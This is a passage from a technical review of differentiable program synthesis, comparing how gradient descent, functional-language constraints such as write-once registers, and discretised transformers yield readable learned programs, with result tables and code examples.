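| Fetch an array element (assembly language) | $10^{13}$ | 90% | 16% | 10.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Subtract 1 from every array element (blocks with jumps) | $10^{19}$ | 5% | 0.04% | Not in 4 hours | 559 s |
| Find the $k$th element of a linked list (blocks with jumps) | $10^{33}$ | 0% | 0% | Not in 4 hours | 5,493 s |

The percentages are the shares of training runs that reached a correct program. On the circuit for adding three bits, none of 2,400 runs succeeded, and with five times as much training only three did. No method solved a thirteenth task, merging two sorted lists, even in 40 hours. The merging program needs 69 steps, and there are about $10^{103}$ candidates.

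Gradient descent in TerpreT has trouble partly because it keeps a separate distribution for each variable and doesn't record how the variables are related. If a register is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and the program copies it to a second register, the two are always equal. But the interpreter has only the two separate distributions, so it computes the probability that they are equal as one half.

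A puzzle with no program in it at all shows how training gets stuck. Take $K$ bits in a ring, fix the first at 0 and require every pair of neighbours to be equal. The only solution is all zeros, and a person can find it by going round the ring. Now suppose that gradient descent has a bit with probability $p$ of being 1, between a neighbour at 0 and a neighbour at 1. The estimated probability that it equals both is

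$$(1-p)\,p$$

which is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the bit stays there. The neighbour at 1 stays put as well, if the bit on its other side is also 1. Gaunt proves that there are at least $2^{(K-1)/2}$ dead ends of this kind, or about 46,000 for 32 bits. Plain gradient descent solved every ring of four bits, 14% of rings of 16 and none of 32. Adding noise to the gradients and tuning the settings helped up to 64 bits, but nothing worked at 128.

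A failure like this is at least easy to recognise, because a parameter stuck at one half has no most probable value and so there is no program to read off. There is no comparable sign when an NTM has learned a bad procedure.

Gradient descent also did better when it had more resources than the program needed. For the three-bit adder, none of 20 runs succeeded with the minimum of four wires and five gates, but nine of 20 did with eight wires and 30 gates. With the extra parameters, training seems to only slow down at some points where it would otherwise get stuck. The resulting circuit contains useless gates that someone has to remove to make it easy to read.

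These results are strong evidence for using a discrete solver when the examples consist of small integers and the only aim is to get a program. Gradient descent is still worth using because a differentiable interpreter can be part of a larger network that also learns to read images or text.

### Writing part of the program by hand

Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, made the search easier by having a programmer write most of the code. Their system runs programs in Forth, a language that keeps its data on stacks. A program can contain slots, which are small neural networks that fill gaps in the code. At each step the machine applies every command $w_i$ in the program to its current state $S_n$ and blends the results:

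$$S_{n+1} = \sum_i c_i\, w_i(S_n)$$

The weight $c_i$ is the probability that the program is currently at command $i$. In their bubble sort, one sweep through the list amounts to this, translated into Python:

```python
def bubble(stack):
    if len(stack) > 1:
        if slot(stack[-1], stack[-2]) == "swap":
            stack[-1], stack[-2] = stack[-2], stack[-1]
        top = stack.pop()
        bubble(stack)
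        stack.append(top)
```

The slot only has to learn to detect when two numbers are in the wrong order. After training on lists of two or three numbers, without traces, the program sorted lists of 64 perfectly. In a second version, the slot also had to learn how to rearrange the numbers, and the program did equally well. For addition, the programmer supplied the loop over columns, and the slots learned to add two digits and a carry.

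Training on longer inputs, the usual remedy for poor generalisation, made the results worse. After training on lists of four, the simpler sorting program placed only about 21% of the numbers in a list of 64 correctly. Sorting four numbers takes the machine through 120 states, and gradients that pass back through so many steps become unstable.

A slot is still a neural network, but it can have few enough possible inputs to check them all. The sorting slot receives two digits, so it has 100 possible inputs. An addition slot has 200, because it also receives a carry of 0 or 1. A reader could run the trained slot on every input, replace it with a table of the results, and then prove by induction that the whole program works for every length. Bošnjak and colleagues did not report doing this, but it would be much simpler than constructing $V$ for an NPI, because everything outside the slot is ordinary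 code.

That advantage disappears when a slot depends on text. The researchers also trained an LSTM to read arithmetic problems, such as one about a florist who has 50 roses, sells 15 and picks 21 more. Four slots determined the operations and their order, and the system answered 96% of the problems correctly. For any one problem, a reader can see the calculation, here 50 − 15 + 21, but not why the system chose subtraction for "sold", because that depends on the LSTM's weights.

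### Source code that calls neural networks

Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries*, extended TerpreT so that the program is learned source code and neural networks are functions it can call. They named the extension Neural TerpreT. In one task, the system sees a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits and has to add the two on the right. It learns only from the total, and nobody tells it which digit is which. A correct program looks like this:

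```
R0 = READ            # top-left digit
R1 = MOVE_EAST       # top-right digit
R2 = MOVE_SOUTH      # bottom-right digit
R3 = ADD(R1, R2)
```

Each READ or MOVE applies a neural network to the image in the current square. After a series of eight tasks, the system answered 86% to 87% of the addition problems correctly, while the best purely neural alternative got 60%. Each sum depends on recognizing two digits correctly, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the digit network.

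Each new task may introduce at most one untrained network. If a program could choose between several, and that choice were itself a soft parameter, they would train as one big network and could not be separated afterwards. A readable program with calls to `net_0` and `net_1` is useful only if each network has a distinct job.

The hardest task was to evaluate a handwritten arithmetic expression from left to right. The correct program is a loop that alternates between reading a symbol and applying an operation. Training used expressions with only two digits, and just two of 100 runs found the loop, although there are only about a million possible programs. If the digits had been given as numbers instead of handwriting, it would have been possible to try every program.

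In those two cases the code provably works for expressions of any length. The digit network has no such guarantee, since its accuracy levelled off at 97.5%. If its errors are independent, it reads all the digits correctly in about 95% of expressions with two digits and 67% of those with 16. A reader can work out from the code how changing a plus sign to a minus would affect the result, but has to test the network to find out how it would read a 7 with a bar through it.

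A natural response to the two successes in 100 is to use each kind of search where it works best. *HOUDINI* (2018) uses symbolic search to choose the program's structure and gradient descent to train the neural functions inside it. A symbolic search can change a whole loop in one step, which gradient descent cannot do. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) draws on program sketches for its initial library of algorithms, so a model can learn a harder algorithm mostly by combining existing parts. Both approaches leave less for gradient descent to learn than TerpreT did, but someone has to supply the parts or the language that the search uses.

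## What immutable data and other functional constraints contribute

Gradient descent rarely finds a program from random starting probabilities, partly because of the programming language it must use. Feser and colleagues kept the training method but changed the language. They added four features inspired by functional programming to a differentiable interpreter and measured how often training then found a correct program. *Neural Functional Programming* (Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2017), a version submitted to a conference, motivates the change by noting that designs such as the NTM imitate computer hardware, while programmers moved to higher-level languages long ago because these make mistakes less likely.

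The experiments in this work gave mixed results for immutable data and did not test whether pure functions help. Penkov and Ramamoorthy nevertheless cite it as showing that both improve the performance of neural interpreters.

### A small language for lists

All the programs in the study work on lists. The memory is an array of cells, each containing a number and a pointer to the next cell. A pointer of 0 marks the end of a list. The list [4, 7] could be stored as (4, 2) in cell 1 and (7, 0) in cell 2. The instruction `cons` creates a cell, `head` returns its number and `tail` returns its pointer. The other instructions do simple arithmetic, compare numbers, combine Booleans, supply the constants 0 and 1, or do nothing.

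As in other differentiable interpreters, every value is a probability distribution during training. To compare a list with the right answer, the system follows the pointers from the address that the program returned. If $a_i$ is the address of the $i$th cell, $v_i$ the $i$th number, and $d_c$ and $p_c$ the number and pointer in cell $c$, then

$$v_i = \sum_c [a_i{=}c]\; d_c, \qquad a_{i+1} = \sum_c [a_i{=}c]\; p_c$$

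It therefore doesn't matter which cells the program used. But any uncertainty about one pointer carries over to every later element of the list.

### One memory cell per step

A conventional way to find free memory is to keep a pointer to the next unused cell and move it forward after each `cons`. Feser and colleagues tried this first and found that it substantially harmed learning. In their example, the pointer starts at 1, and the first instruction stores the number 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. The second instruction does the same with the number 2.

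| First instruction | Second instruction | Probability | Pointer afterwards | Number in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.25 | 1 | 0 (empty) |
| Store 1 | Nothing | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | Store 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Store 1 | Store 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |

The pointer is now at 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and cell 1 contains 0, 1 or 2 with the same probabilities. The uncertainty grows in longer programs. After 11 such instructions, the pointer has 12 possible positions, none with a probability above 0.23.

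The blur also interferes with training. If gradient descent raises the probability that the first instruction stores its number to 0.6, the chance that cell 1 contains a 2 falls from 0.25 to 0.2, even though the first instruction never stores a 2.

The solution was to give every time step its own cell. A `cons` at step 5 always fills cell 5, and any other instruction at that step leaves it at its default value of 0. In the example, cell 1 then contains 1 or 0 and cell 2 contains 2 or 0, each with probability 0.5. Each cell depends only on what happened at its own step. The system can also keep a single copy of the memory instead of one per step, which saves more space than the unused cells waste.

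Cells were already immutable in the first design, since the pointer only moved forward to fresh ones. Immutability alone therefore did not prevent the blur, and the improvement came from assigning each result a location in advance.

### Loops and combinators

The baseline language builds loops out of jumps to other lines. Uncertainty about a jump makes the current line uncertain, which causes the same blurring that Bunel and colleagues found. Feser and colleagues replaced the jumps with a template with a loop over the elements of a list and some lines before and after it. The interpreter unrolls the loop for the longest list allowed, so the current line is always certain. Conditions select between two values instead of two places in the program.

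A further version replaces the plain loop with three combinators, which are functions that take another function as an argument. `mapi` applies a function to each element and returns a new list. `zipWithi` does the same with two lists in parallel. `foldli` goes through a list and updates a running value:

```python
def foldli(items, acc, f):
    for idx, element in enumerate(items):
        acc = f(acc, element, idx)
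    return acc
```

The final "i" in `foldli` means that the function passed to it also receives the index of the current element, `idx`. To find the length of a list, for example, the system can use `foldli` with a function that returns `idx + 1`. It doesn't have to learn how to go through a list or keep count.

### Registers that a program writes only once

Many random starting programs overwrote their input or an intermediate result they needed later. Suppose one of three registers holds the input, and each instruction spreads its output evenly over all three. Each instruction then replaces a third of what remains of the input, and after ten instructions less than 2% is left.

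With write-once registers, each line stores its result in its own register, which later lines can read but not change. Inside a combinator's function, a line can read the function's arguments, the registers written before the loop, and the results of earlier lines in the same pass.

Feser and colleagues used write-once registers only in the versions with combinators, because a program with a loop needs some way to accumulate a result. In `foldli`, this result is held in `acc`, which changes on every pass. That overwriting happens in fixed code, which the system doesn't have to learn. So we can't infer from the results what effect write-once registers would have in a language without combinators.

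The change also combines two effects. A line can no longer overwrite an earlier value, and the system no longer has to learn where each line puts its result. A language in which line 1 writes to register 1, line 2 to register 2 and so on, returning to register 1 after line 4, would separate the two effects, because it would fix the destinations but still allow overwriting. The paper doesn't report such a test, but the experience with memory cells suggests that the fixed destinations may matter more.

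For 11-line programs without a loop, write-once registers increased the number of possible programs from about $10^{28}$ to $10^{39}$, so a smaller search space doesn't explain the benefit.

### Separate storage for each type

Training also got stuck on programs that mixed up types, for instance by adding a memory address to a number. Feser and colleagues first added a type-error penalty to the loss. The penalty neither helped nor hurt, probably because the loss already penalised wrong answers.

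They then made such errors impossible by giving each register three slots, for an integer, a pointer and a Boolean. Each instruction reads only the slot of the type it needs. It writes its result to the matching slot and sets the other two to 0. Separate slots also allow addresses and numbers to have different ranges.

### How often training succeeded

For each task, the researchers drew three sets of five examples and trained from 100 random starting points on each set, for a total of 300 runs. They discretised every learned program and counted a run as successful if the program solved all five training examples and 25 new ones. Almost every program that solved all its training examples also solved the new ones.

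This makes a low success rate less of a problem, because a user can restart training until the loss reaches zero. If 18% of runs succeed, ten runs have about an 86% chance of producing at least one correct program.

On tasks without loops, such as making a list of $k$ copies of a number, giving every step its own memory cell clearly helped, and so did separating the types. The next tasks needed a loop over a list. The program had only two lines, both inside the loop, except in the version with jumps, which had six lines in total. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

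| Task | Jumps | Plain loop | Combinators | Combinators, write-once registers | Combinators, types | Combinators, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a list | 0 | 15.67 | 43.67 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Reverse a list | 0 | 86.33 | 41.33 | 46.33 | 32.67 | 48.33 |
| Sum of a list | 0 | 32.67 | 30.67 | 88.33 | 41 | 91.67 |

Write-once registers made a large difference for length and sum, with or without types. Training never succeeded with jumps, even when every step had its own memory cell, so some kind of loop was the most important of the four features on these tasks.

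The plain loop, which had neither types nor write-once registers, did far better than any combinator version at reversing a list. One reason may be that it needs only one correct line, `r2 = cons(element, r2)`, which builds up the result by reusing a register. In the combinator versions, the system also has to choose `foldli` over the other two combinators and give it the right starting value. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a plain loop can also find a list's length with a single line, `r2 = r2 + 1`, and only 15.67% of runs solved that task.

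### What happened with more room

The main experiment had 13 tasks and allowed one line before the loop, three inside it and two after it. The number of possible programs rose from about $10^7$ to $10^{20}$. The table again shows percentages of successful runs, here for nine of the tasks. The last column shows whether λ², a conventional program synthesiser, solved the task.

| Task | Plain loop | Combinators | Combinators, write-once registers | Combinators, types | Combinators, both | λ² |
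|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 96.33 | 98.67 | Yes |
| Reverse | 9.67 | 8.33 | 2.67 | 10.33 | 18 | Yes |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 1 | 38.33 | 38 | Yes |
| Add two lists element by element | 0 | 33.67 | 43.67 | 32.33 | 43.33 | Yes |
| Add 1 to every element | 0 | 97 | 99.33 | 98 | 99.67 | Yes |
| Maximum | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 5.67 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Element at a given index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
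| Second-to-last element | 23 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | No |
| Reverse and add 1 to every element | 6.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes |

The most impressive result for write-once registers was in the small programs, where they raised the success rate for length from 43.67% to 100%. When the programs had four more lines, the rate was below 1% with or without write-once registers, and only separating the types raised it again.

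Across all 13 tasks, adding write-once registers to the typed version raised eight success rates, lowered four and left one at zero, and the average rose from 29.9% to 31.1%. Adding types to the version with write-once registers raised the average from 19.1% to 31.1%, mostly through gains on the length and sum tasks. Many of the differences due to write-once registers are too small to mean much. On the sum task, the two typed versions differ by one successful run out of 300, and because each task has only three sets of examples, the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 300 independent runs.

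The combinators also had mixed effects. A plain loop that adds each new element to the front of a list produces the list backwards. With such a loop, the model could learn to reverse a list while adding 1 to every element, but it never learned to add 1 and keep the order. With `mapi` the pattern was the opposite, and nearly every run learned to add 1 in order. The near-perfect success rates on tasks like this mainly show that the designers had built most of the solution into the language.

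### When overwriting helps

Finding the second-to-last element is the clearest case against write-once registers. With types and ordinary registers, one successful run found a solution that, without its unused lines, amounts to this:

```python
def second_to_last(items):
    previous = 0
    answer = 0
    for element in items:
        answer = previous
        previous = element
    return answer
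```

For the list [4, 7, 9], `answer` is 0, then 4, then 7. The program works because `previous` keeps its value from one pass to the next and then changes.

The plain loop's solution is more surprising. It adds a meaningless cell to the front of the list and goes through the original and extended lists in parallel. Its position in the extended list is always one element behind, so when the original ends, the program returns the element before last.

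A write-once program can also do this within the same template, by reversing the list with `foldli`, dropping the first element and returning the next. None of the 600 runs with write-once registers learned this program. This is not surprising, since only 18% of runs in the best version learned to reverse a list at all, and this program needs two more correct lines.

Feser and colleagues concluded that it might work best to make registers write-once by default and keep a few ordinary ones for temporary values, but they did not test this combination.

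### A conventional synthesiser is usually better

λ² dates from 2015 and doesn't use gradient descent. Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig, in *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples*, describe how it searches for the simplest functional program that fits a set of examples. It starts with incomplete programs such as "apply some unknown function $f$ to every element". It considers only those whose types fit the examples, and uses logic to rule out more of them or to simplify the problem. If [1, 2] should become [3, 4], for instance, then $f$ must turn 1 into 3 and 2 into 4, and λ² can look for $f$ separately. If [1, 1] should become [2, 3], no such $f$ exists, and λ² drops the idea without trying a single function.

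That last step depends on purity. A function with a hidden counter could return 2 on the first call and 3 on the second, so λ² could not rule it out. Purity and types therefore narrow this search without any neural network.

In the comparison, λ² solved all three simple tasks and 10 of the 13 larger ones. On several of those 10, including the maximum and the sum, most gradient-descent runs failed even in the best version of the language. Feser and colleagues report that λ² can find programs in milliseconds, but some harder problems take much longer. It took 114.65 seconds to find a program that drops each student's lowest score from a list of lists.

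Feser and colleagues write that λ² did better than gradient descent with few exceptions, all on long programs without loops. Their table has three more exceptions. λ² found no program within ten minutes for returning the element at a given index, finding the last position of a given value or returning the second-to-last element, while gradient descent solved each of these tasks at least once. Gradient descent succeeded in only three of 300 runs on the first task and one of 300 on the second. The comparison may have favoured it on those two tasks, because `foldli` supplies the index of each element and an ordinary fold doesn't.

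For small list programs like these, a tool like λ² is a better first choice for anyone who wants readable code. Feser and colleagues think differentiable languages have a future in problems that such tools handle badly, such as those involving images or hints in ordinary language.

The choice of language matters for conventional solvers too. In Gaunt's tests, Sketch needed about an hour and a half to find the program for the $k$th element of a linked list in the language of blocks with jumps, but only 16.8 seconds in an equally expressive language biased towards code with few branches.

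### Learning from a few examples

Feser and colleagues also expected that a network with a neural controller would need more examples than a system that learns source code. They tested this with a simplified Neural Random-Access Machine on their easiest task, computing the length of a list. They removed the WRITE module, so the machine could not change its memory, and limited lists to five elements.

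One version had only the three modules that a perfect solution needs, which left about 600 possible circuits per step. The other two versions had all six remaining modules, one with a single copy of each and the other with two. After a broad search for good training settings, the researchers reduced the training set from 200 examples to 10. With fewer than 50 examples, only the three-module version ever succeeded. The best functional language had learned the same task from five examples in every run.

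This doesn't show that source code is the reason. The functional language has a loop that delivers each element and its index, while the Neural Random-Access Machine must learn to alternate between following a pointer and increasing a counter. Feser and colleagues' own source-code language also failed to learn length from five examples when it had only jumps. A fairer test would give the neural controller the same built-in loop.

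The comparison also provides little evidence about immutable data, because the losing system, the Neural Random-Access Machine, already had a limited form of write-once storage. The researchers point out that each of its modules writes to its own fixed register, which stays unchanged until the next step.

### Are the resulting programs easier to read?

All the figures so far measure how often training succeeded. Nobody in the study had to explain a learned program or predict what it would do, so it doesn't tell us whether write-once registers help a reader. The programs themselves give some indication. This one finds the length of a list and comes from the version with types and write-once registers:

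```
r0 = items
r1 = 0
r2 = tail(r0)                           # no effect
r3 = foldli(r0, r0, (element, acc, idx) ->
         c0 = idx + 1
         c1 = if r1 then r2 else c0     # no effect
         c2 = (c0 == element)           # no effect
         return c0)
r4 = if r2 then r3 else r3              # no effect
r5 = r3 + r2                            # no effect
return r3
```

Only two of the seven learned lines affect the result. You can find them easily by working backwards from `r3`, because each name refers to only one value. In a program that reuses its registers, you would also have to check which value a register holds at each point.

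The rule that prevents type errors during training makes the program harder to read in one respect, because it allows code that looks like a type error. The second argument of `foldli` should be a starting number, but here it is `r0`, the list. This works because the integer slot of `r0` contains 0. Another learned program contains the line `r2 = r0 + 1`, where `r0` is again a list and the result is 1.

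A program from the version with a plain loop and ordinary registers shows what can go wrong without the constraints. It checks whether any element of a list is greater than $k$:

```
r0 = items
r1 = k
r2 = (r2 == r1)
for element in r0:
    r0 = if r2 then element else r1     # no effect
    r0 = element > r1
    r2 = r2 or r0
r2 = r2 or r0
r1 = r2 or r2                           # no effect
return r2
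```

The third line reads `r2` before the program has written anything to it. If unused registers start at 0, `r2` becomes true whenever $k$ is 0, and the program returns "yes" even for a list of zeros. This input is rare enough that 30 random examples could easily miss it. Write-once registers would have prevented this form of the fault, because a line can refer only to registers that already have a value.

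In these examples, write-once registers make it easier to trace a value and rule out some mistakes. But a reader can understand either program, and could find the fault in the second, because both consist of named instructions with known effects. They have this form because training learns source code instead of a neural controller, which is also the reason Gaunt gives for why such programs are readable. The functional constraints help indirectly when they make training more likely to find a program at all.

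Functional constraints also don't help explain a network that was already trained without them. Even a readable write-once program for copying a list doesn't describe how a particular Neural Turing Machine (NTM) copies one.

### Later evidence

Later researchers adopted these ideas more often than they tested them. Gaunt and colleagues gave each line its own immutable register in their programs for adding handwritten digits. They credited the idea to Feser and colleagues but reported no comparison with ordinary registers. *HOUDINI* uses symbolic search to choose the program structure and keeps the functional combinators. On a task of finding the shortest path through a grid of images, it found a program with the structure of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for such problems, with a neural network for one of the steps.

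The closest later test of write-once storage, though built for a different purpose, is the differentiable interpreter in Sheneman's *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026). It covers a large part of Scheme, a language in the LISP family. The program's structure is fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only its numerical constants. Every `cons` creates a new memory slot that nothing can overwrite. When Sheneman instead used a fixed block of memory and overwrote parts of it, training broke down after several dozen `cons` operations, but the interpreter needs hundreds.

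To calculate how a product $x \cdot y$ changes with $x$, backpropagation needs the value $y$ had when the product was computed, which is lost if the program has since overwritten $y$. Write-once storage avoids this problem, but so does making a new copy of the memory at each step, as an NTM in JAX does. The result is about how to implement a differentiable program, not about whether immutable data make one easier to discover or read.

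Sheneman also tried to learn part of a program's structure by gradient descent. The interpreter's memory slots were write-once and there were only 64 possible combinations, but the recovery rate was 10.8%. Immutable data are therefore not enough to make gradient descent good at finding programs. For the main experiments, a language model proposed the programs and gradient descent fitted their constants.

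Another recent system learns its own programming language instead of using one designed by humans. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) train one network to produce its own instructions together with a second network that executes them. Each program is a sequence of these instructions, and gradient descent can refine the program for a new task. On tests that require combining known operations in new ways, the system does better than several purely neural methods.

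Its programs have the form of code, but a reader can't look up what instruction 17 does, because the answer is in the weights of the second network. The system also doesn't fully discretise a program before running it, so a printed list of instructions would only approximate what it executes. A sequence of discrete steps is therefore not readable unless the reader also knows what each step means. In Feser and colleagues' language, the designers had defined those meanings in advance.

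Experiments with people are needed to find out whether functional constraints help them understand learned programs. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) shows how one could work, although it studied the names and explanations attached to subroutines, not immutable data. Participants who could write a simple Python program examined four programs produced by a synthesiser called DreamCoder. They explained what each subroutine did and then went through a run on a specific input, and the researchers measured their scores and how long they took.

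The same design would work for Feser and colleagues' programs. Half the participants could get a version with write-once registers and the other half an equivalent version that reuses registers, with unused lines removed from both. Participants could explain the program and predict what would happen if someone deleted a line or changed a value halfway through. No such experiment seems to exist yet.

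## Write-once variables and hard choices in later architectures

Feser and colleagues gave each line of a learned program its own register. Some later transformers similarly keep the output of each internal module separate, and their training turns soft choices into hard ones. Researchers can then convert the trained network into Python.

### One new variable per module

An ordinary transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input. Every module (an attention head or a small feedforward network) adds its output to that vector. If a coordinate starts at 0 and one module adds 3 to it and another adds 4, later modules receive only the sum, 7, and not the separate contributions.

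Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that prevents this mixing. They call the trained networks Transformer Programs. Each module $h$ appends its result to the vector instead of adding it:

$$x_i = [x_{i-1};\ h(x_{i-1})]$$

The semicolon means the two parts are joined end to end. Every result becomes a new named variable, and no later module can change it.

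Each attention head also has one selector for its query, one for its key and one for the value it copies. After training, each selector picks exactly one variable. A learned table specifies which key matches each query. The head copies from the closest matching position, or from the start of the sequence if nothing matches. Training begins with soft versions of these choices and gradually sharpens them by lowering a "temperature". At the end, the researchers discretise the network and use a fixed procedure to translate it into Python.

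In the simplest example of a Transformer Program, letters and numbers alternate, as in `a1b2b2a`, and the network must output the number that followed the last letter earlier in the sequence, which here is 1. The network's two heads, one in each layer, together find the closest position whose previous token matches the current one and copy the token there. Huang and colleagues recovered the same rule from a copying transformer. This program got every test example right. Harder tasks also need heads that count matches and feedforward modules that act as lookup tables. With these additions, Transformer Programs reached more than 99% accuracy on five of seven small algorithmic tasks. The worst result was 75.69%, for listing symbols in order of frequency.

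The programs are often clumsy. A sorting program had about 300 lines and relied on several rules of thumb. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the first two places and to a 4 when filling the next four. A hand-written sorting program in RASP needs only two layers with one head.

### Finding bugs in a converted program

A Transformer Program computes the same function as the discretised network it came from, so it has the highest grade of fidelity by construction. It may still give wrong answers or differ greatly from the soft network that existed earlier in training. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied both problems in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*.

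An answer counted as correct only if every token in it was correct. In the first round of training, the best frequency-ranking model got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. For adding numbers of one or two digits, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%. A later addition model, with more modules and a different mix of training examples, got 76.30% of complete answers right.

Another program had to label each symbol with the number of times it appears. It passed every sampled test, but a formal verifier found that it answers "six" when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers comes from the training data and stops at six. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with high counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. But the missing label was only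 part of the problem. A separate model of the same design had failed on 42 inputs, and in 36 of them the highest count was six, which was already on the list.

Longer programs are much harder to understand. One frequency-ranking program has 96 learned modules and 2,145 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. One of its heads correctly counts four 4s. The final classifier then multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the results to the scores from everything else:

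| Score for the second place | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Each module's result is still available under its own name, but the classifier mixes the results again when it adds up the scores. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

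Making the choices hard can also destroy a good solution. Partway through one addition run, the soft network got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right. Further training gradually sharpened the choices, and the final score was 56.12%. On a harder counting task, five runs all scored above 99.89% while their choices were soft, but their final scores ranged from 32.01% to 100%, and only one run kept its perfect score. A soft network's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how accurate the extracted program will be.

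### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues kept the appended variables in their Discrete Transformer but made each one a single number. If $h_l$ is the list of variables before layer $l$ and $o_l$ contains the layer's results, then

$$h_{l+1} = \text{Concat}(h_l, o_l)$$

Each module selects its inputs $u$ from the list by

$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau)\, h_l$$

where $W_{\text{read}}$ holds a learned score for each variable and $S$ turns the scores into selection weights. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. Suppose two variables have scores of 2 and 1. With an ordinary softmax and no random noise, the first gets a weight of about 0.52 at the start and more than 0.9999 at the end. Later in training, the method also shifts towards a function called sparsemax, which can give weak options a weight of exactly zero.

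Each attention head picks one position and copies a number from it unchanged. All the nonlinear arithmetic happens in small networks that normally take two numbers and return one. The final output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

The extraction method follows this division of labour. The researchers use validation data to test whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small network, they collect inputs and outputs and use PySR, a symbolic regression tool, to find a short formula. They then work backwards from the output, dropping variables with very small output weights and replacing each remaining variable with its definition until only the original inputs are left. Some heads fit neither pattern, but they had no meaningful effect on the answer in the benchmark tasks.

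### From selected variables to one line

One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Rearranged slightly, the extracted program is:

```python
V0 = x                                      # current bit
V1 = previous(x)                            # first head
V2 = previous(x)                            # second head, same result
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61   # small network
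y  = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Multiplying out the `V3` term in the last line gives about $-2.00\,V_0V_1 + 0.82\,V_0 + 0.82\,V_1 + 0.01$. The direct weight on `V0` raises its coefficient to 0.99. `V1` and `V2` are the same bit, and their direct weights together raise the other coefficient to 0.99 as well. After rounding, the program is

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

or, in code, `y = x + prev - 2*x*prev`. It returns 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.

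This substitution is safe because no later module can overwrite `V1`.

The formula may still misdescribe the small network. When the inputs are bits, that network receives only four different pairs of numbers, and many formulas fit four points. For example, the program extracted for the logical AND of two bits divides by `V1 - 0.52`. It gives the right answer for all four pairs, but at `V1 = 0.52` it divides by zero, whereas a small network with finite weights would return a finite number. The formula is therefore reliable only for bits, and it could wrongly predict the effect of setting an internal value to 0.5. A Transformer Program avoids this problem because its lookup tables list every possible input.

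### Results against MIPS

Zhang and colleagues compared their extracted programs with published results for MIPS, which extracts Python from recurrent networks.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved perfectly by MIPS | Solved perfectly by the Discrete Transformer | Discrete Transformer's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic and simple physics | 8 | 6 | 6 | Binary division by 3 (67%), magnetic motion (2%) |
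| Nonlinear arithmetic and logic | 16 | 15 | 14 | Balanced parentheses (98%), binary addition (99%) |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | Not applicable | Errors of 0.0000004 to 0.009 | |

MIPS failed on the same tasks except binary addition. The Discrete Transformer's clearest advantage is that it can handle continuous quantities, such as a moving average, without rounding them to integers. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes, so it doesn't cover the full range of MIPS.

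The extracted programs can also depend on the length of the training sequences, which was normally ten. The program for a running sum adds the current number to the one nine places back. This works because the model writes its answers after the ten inputs, so the next input is always nine places behind the latest answer. With 20 inputs, the right distance would be 19. The loops that MIPS produces don't have this problem, but anyone who reads the running-sum program can see the fixed distance and correct it.

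The running sum also shows how a program can keep a changing total without overwriting anything. Each new total becomes another item in the sequence, which the next step reads. This works when the latest answer contains everything the next step needs. Checking parentheses requires the number still open, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't contain. The model for this task probably failed because it had one layer with two heads, so it could combine the current item with at most two others.

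Another experiment made the model learn a different program for the same task. It normally predicted the motion of a spring by $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When the researchers hid the two latest answers, it learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

which one can derive from the usual formula by substituting for $y_{t-1}$. The two programs give the same outputs, but the distances from which a network's heads copy show which one it uses.

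### A neural processor that overwrites its registers

*A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (Silva, 2026) combines hard choices with ordinary registers. The system executes a given program one instruction at a time. Each instruction names an operation, two source registers and a destination. In the main experiments, every register holds 16 numbers between 0 and 1.

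Most of the processor is fixed by design. Its eight operations have fixed formulas. For example, OR takes the larger of two numbers, and SHL (shift left) doubles a number but caps the result at 1. A fixed rule writes the result to the destination and leaves the other registers unchanged. Training adjusts a recurrent controller, a router that selects the operation, and an optional memory with the NTM's content matching, shifts, erase vectors and add vectors. The training data include the correct operation and register values at every step.

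After training on programs of 10 to 60 instructions, the processor executed programs of up to 1,000 instructions with no measurable error. A version that rounded each result to eight bits had an average final error of about 0.0025 at 1,000 instructions. The error disappeared in separate tests in which Silva compared that version with a reference that rounded the same way.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the router receives the operation's name as an input and only has to select that operation. The table shows what happened at 200 instructions when Silva changed parts of the system.

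| Version | Average final error | Correct operation selected |
|---|---|---|
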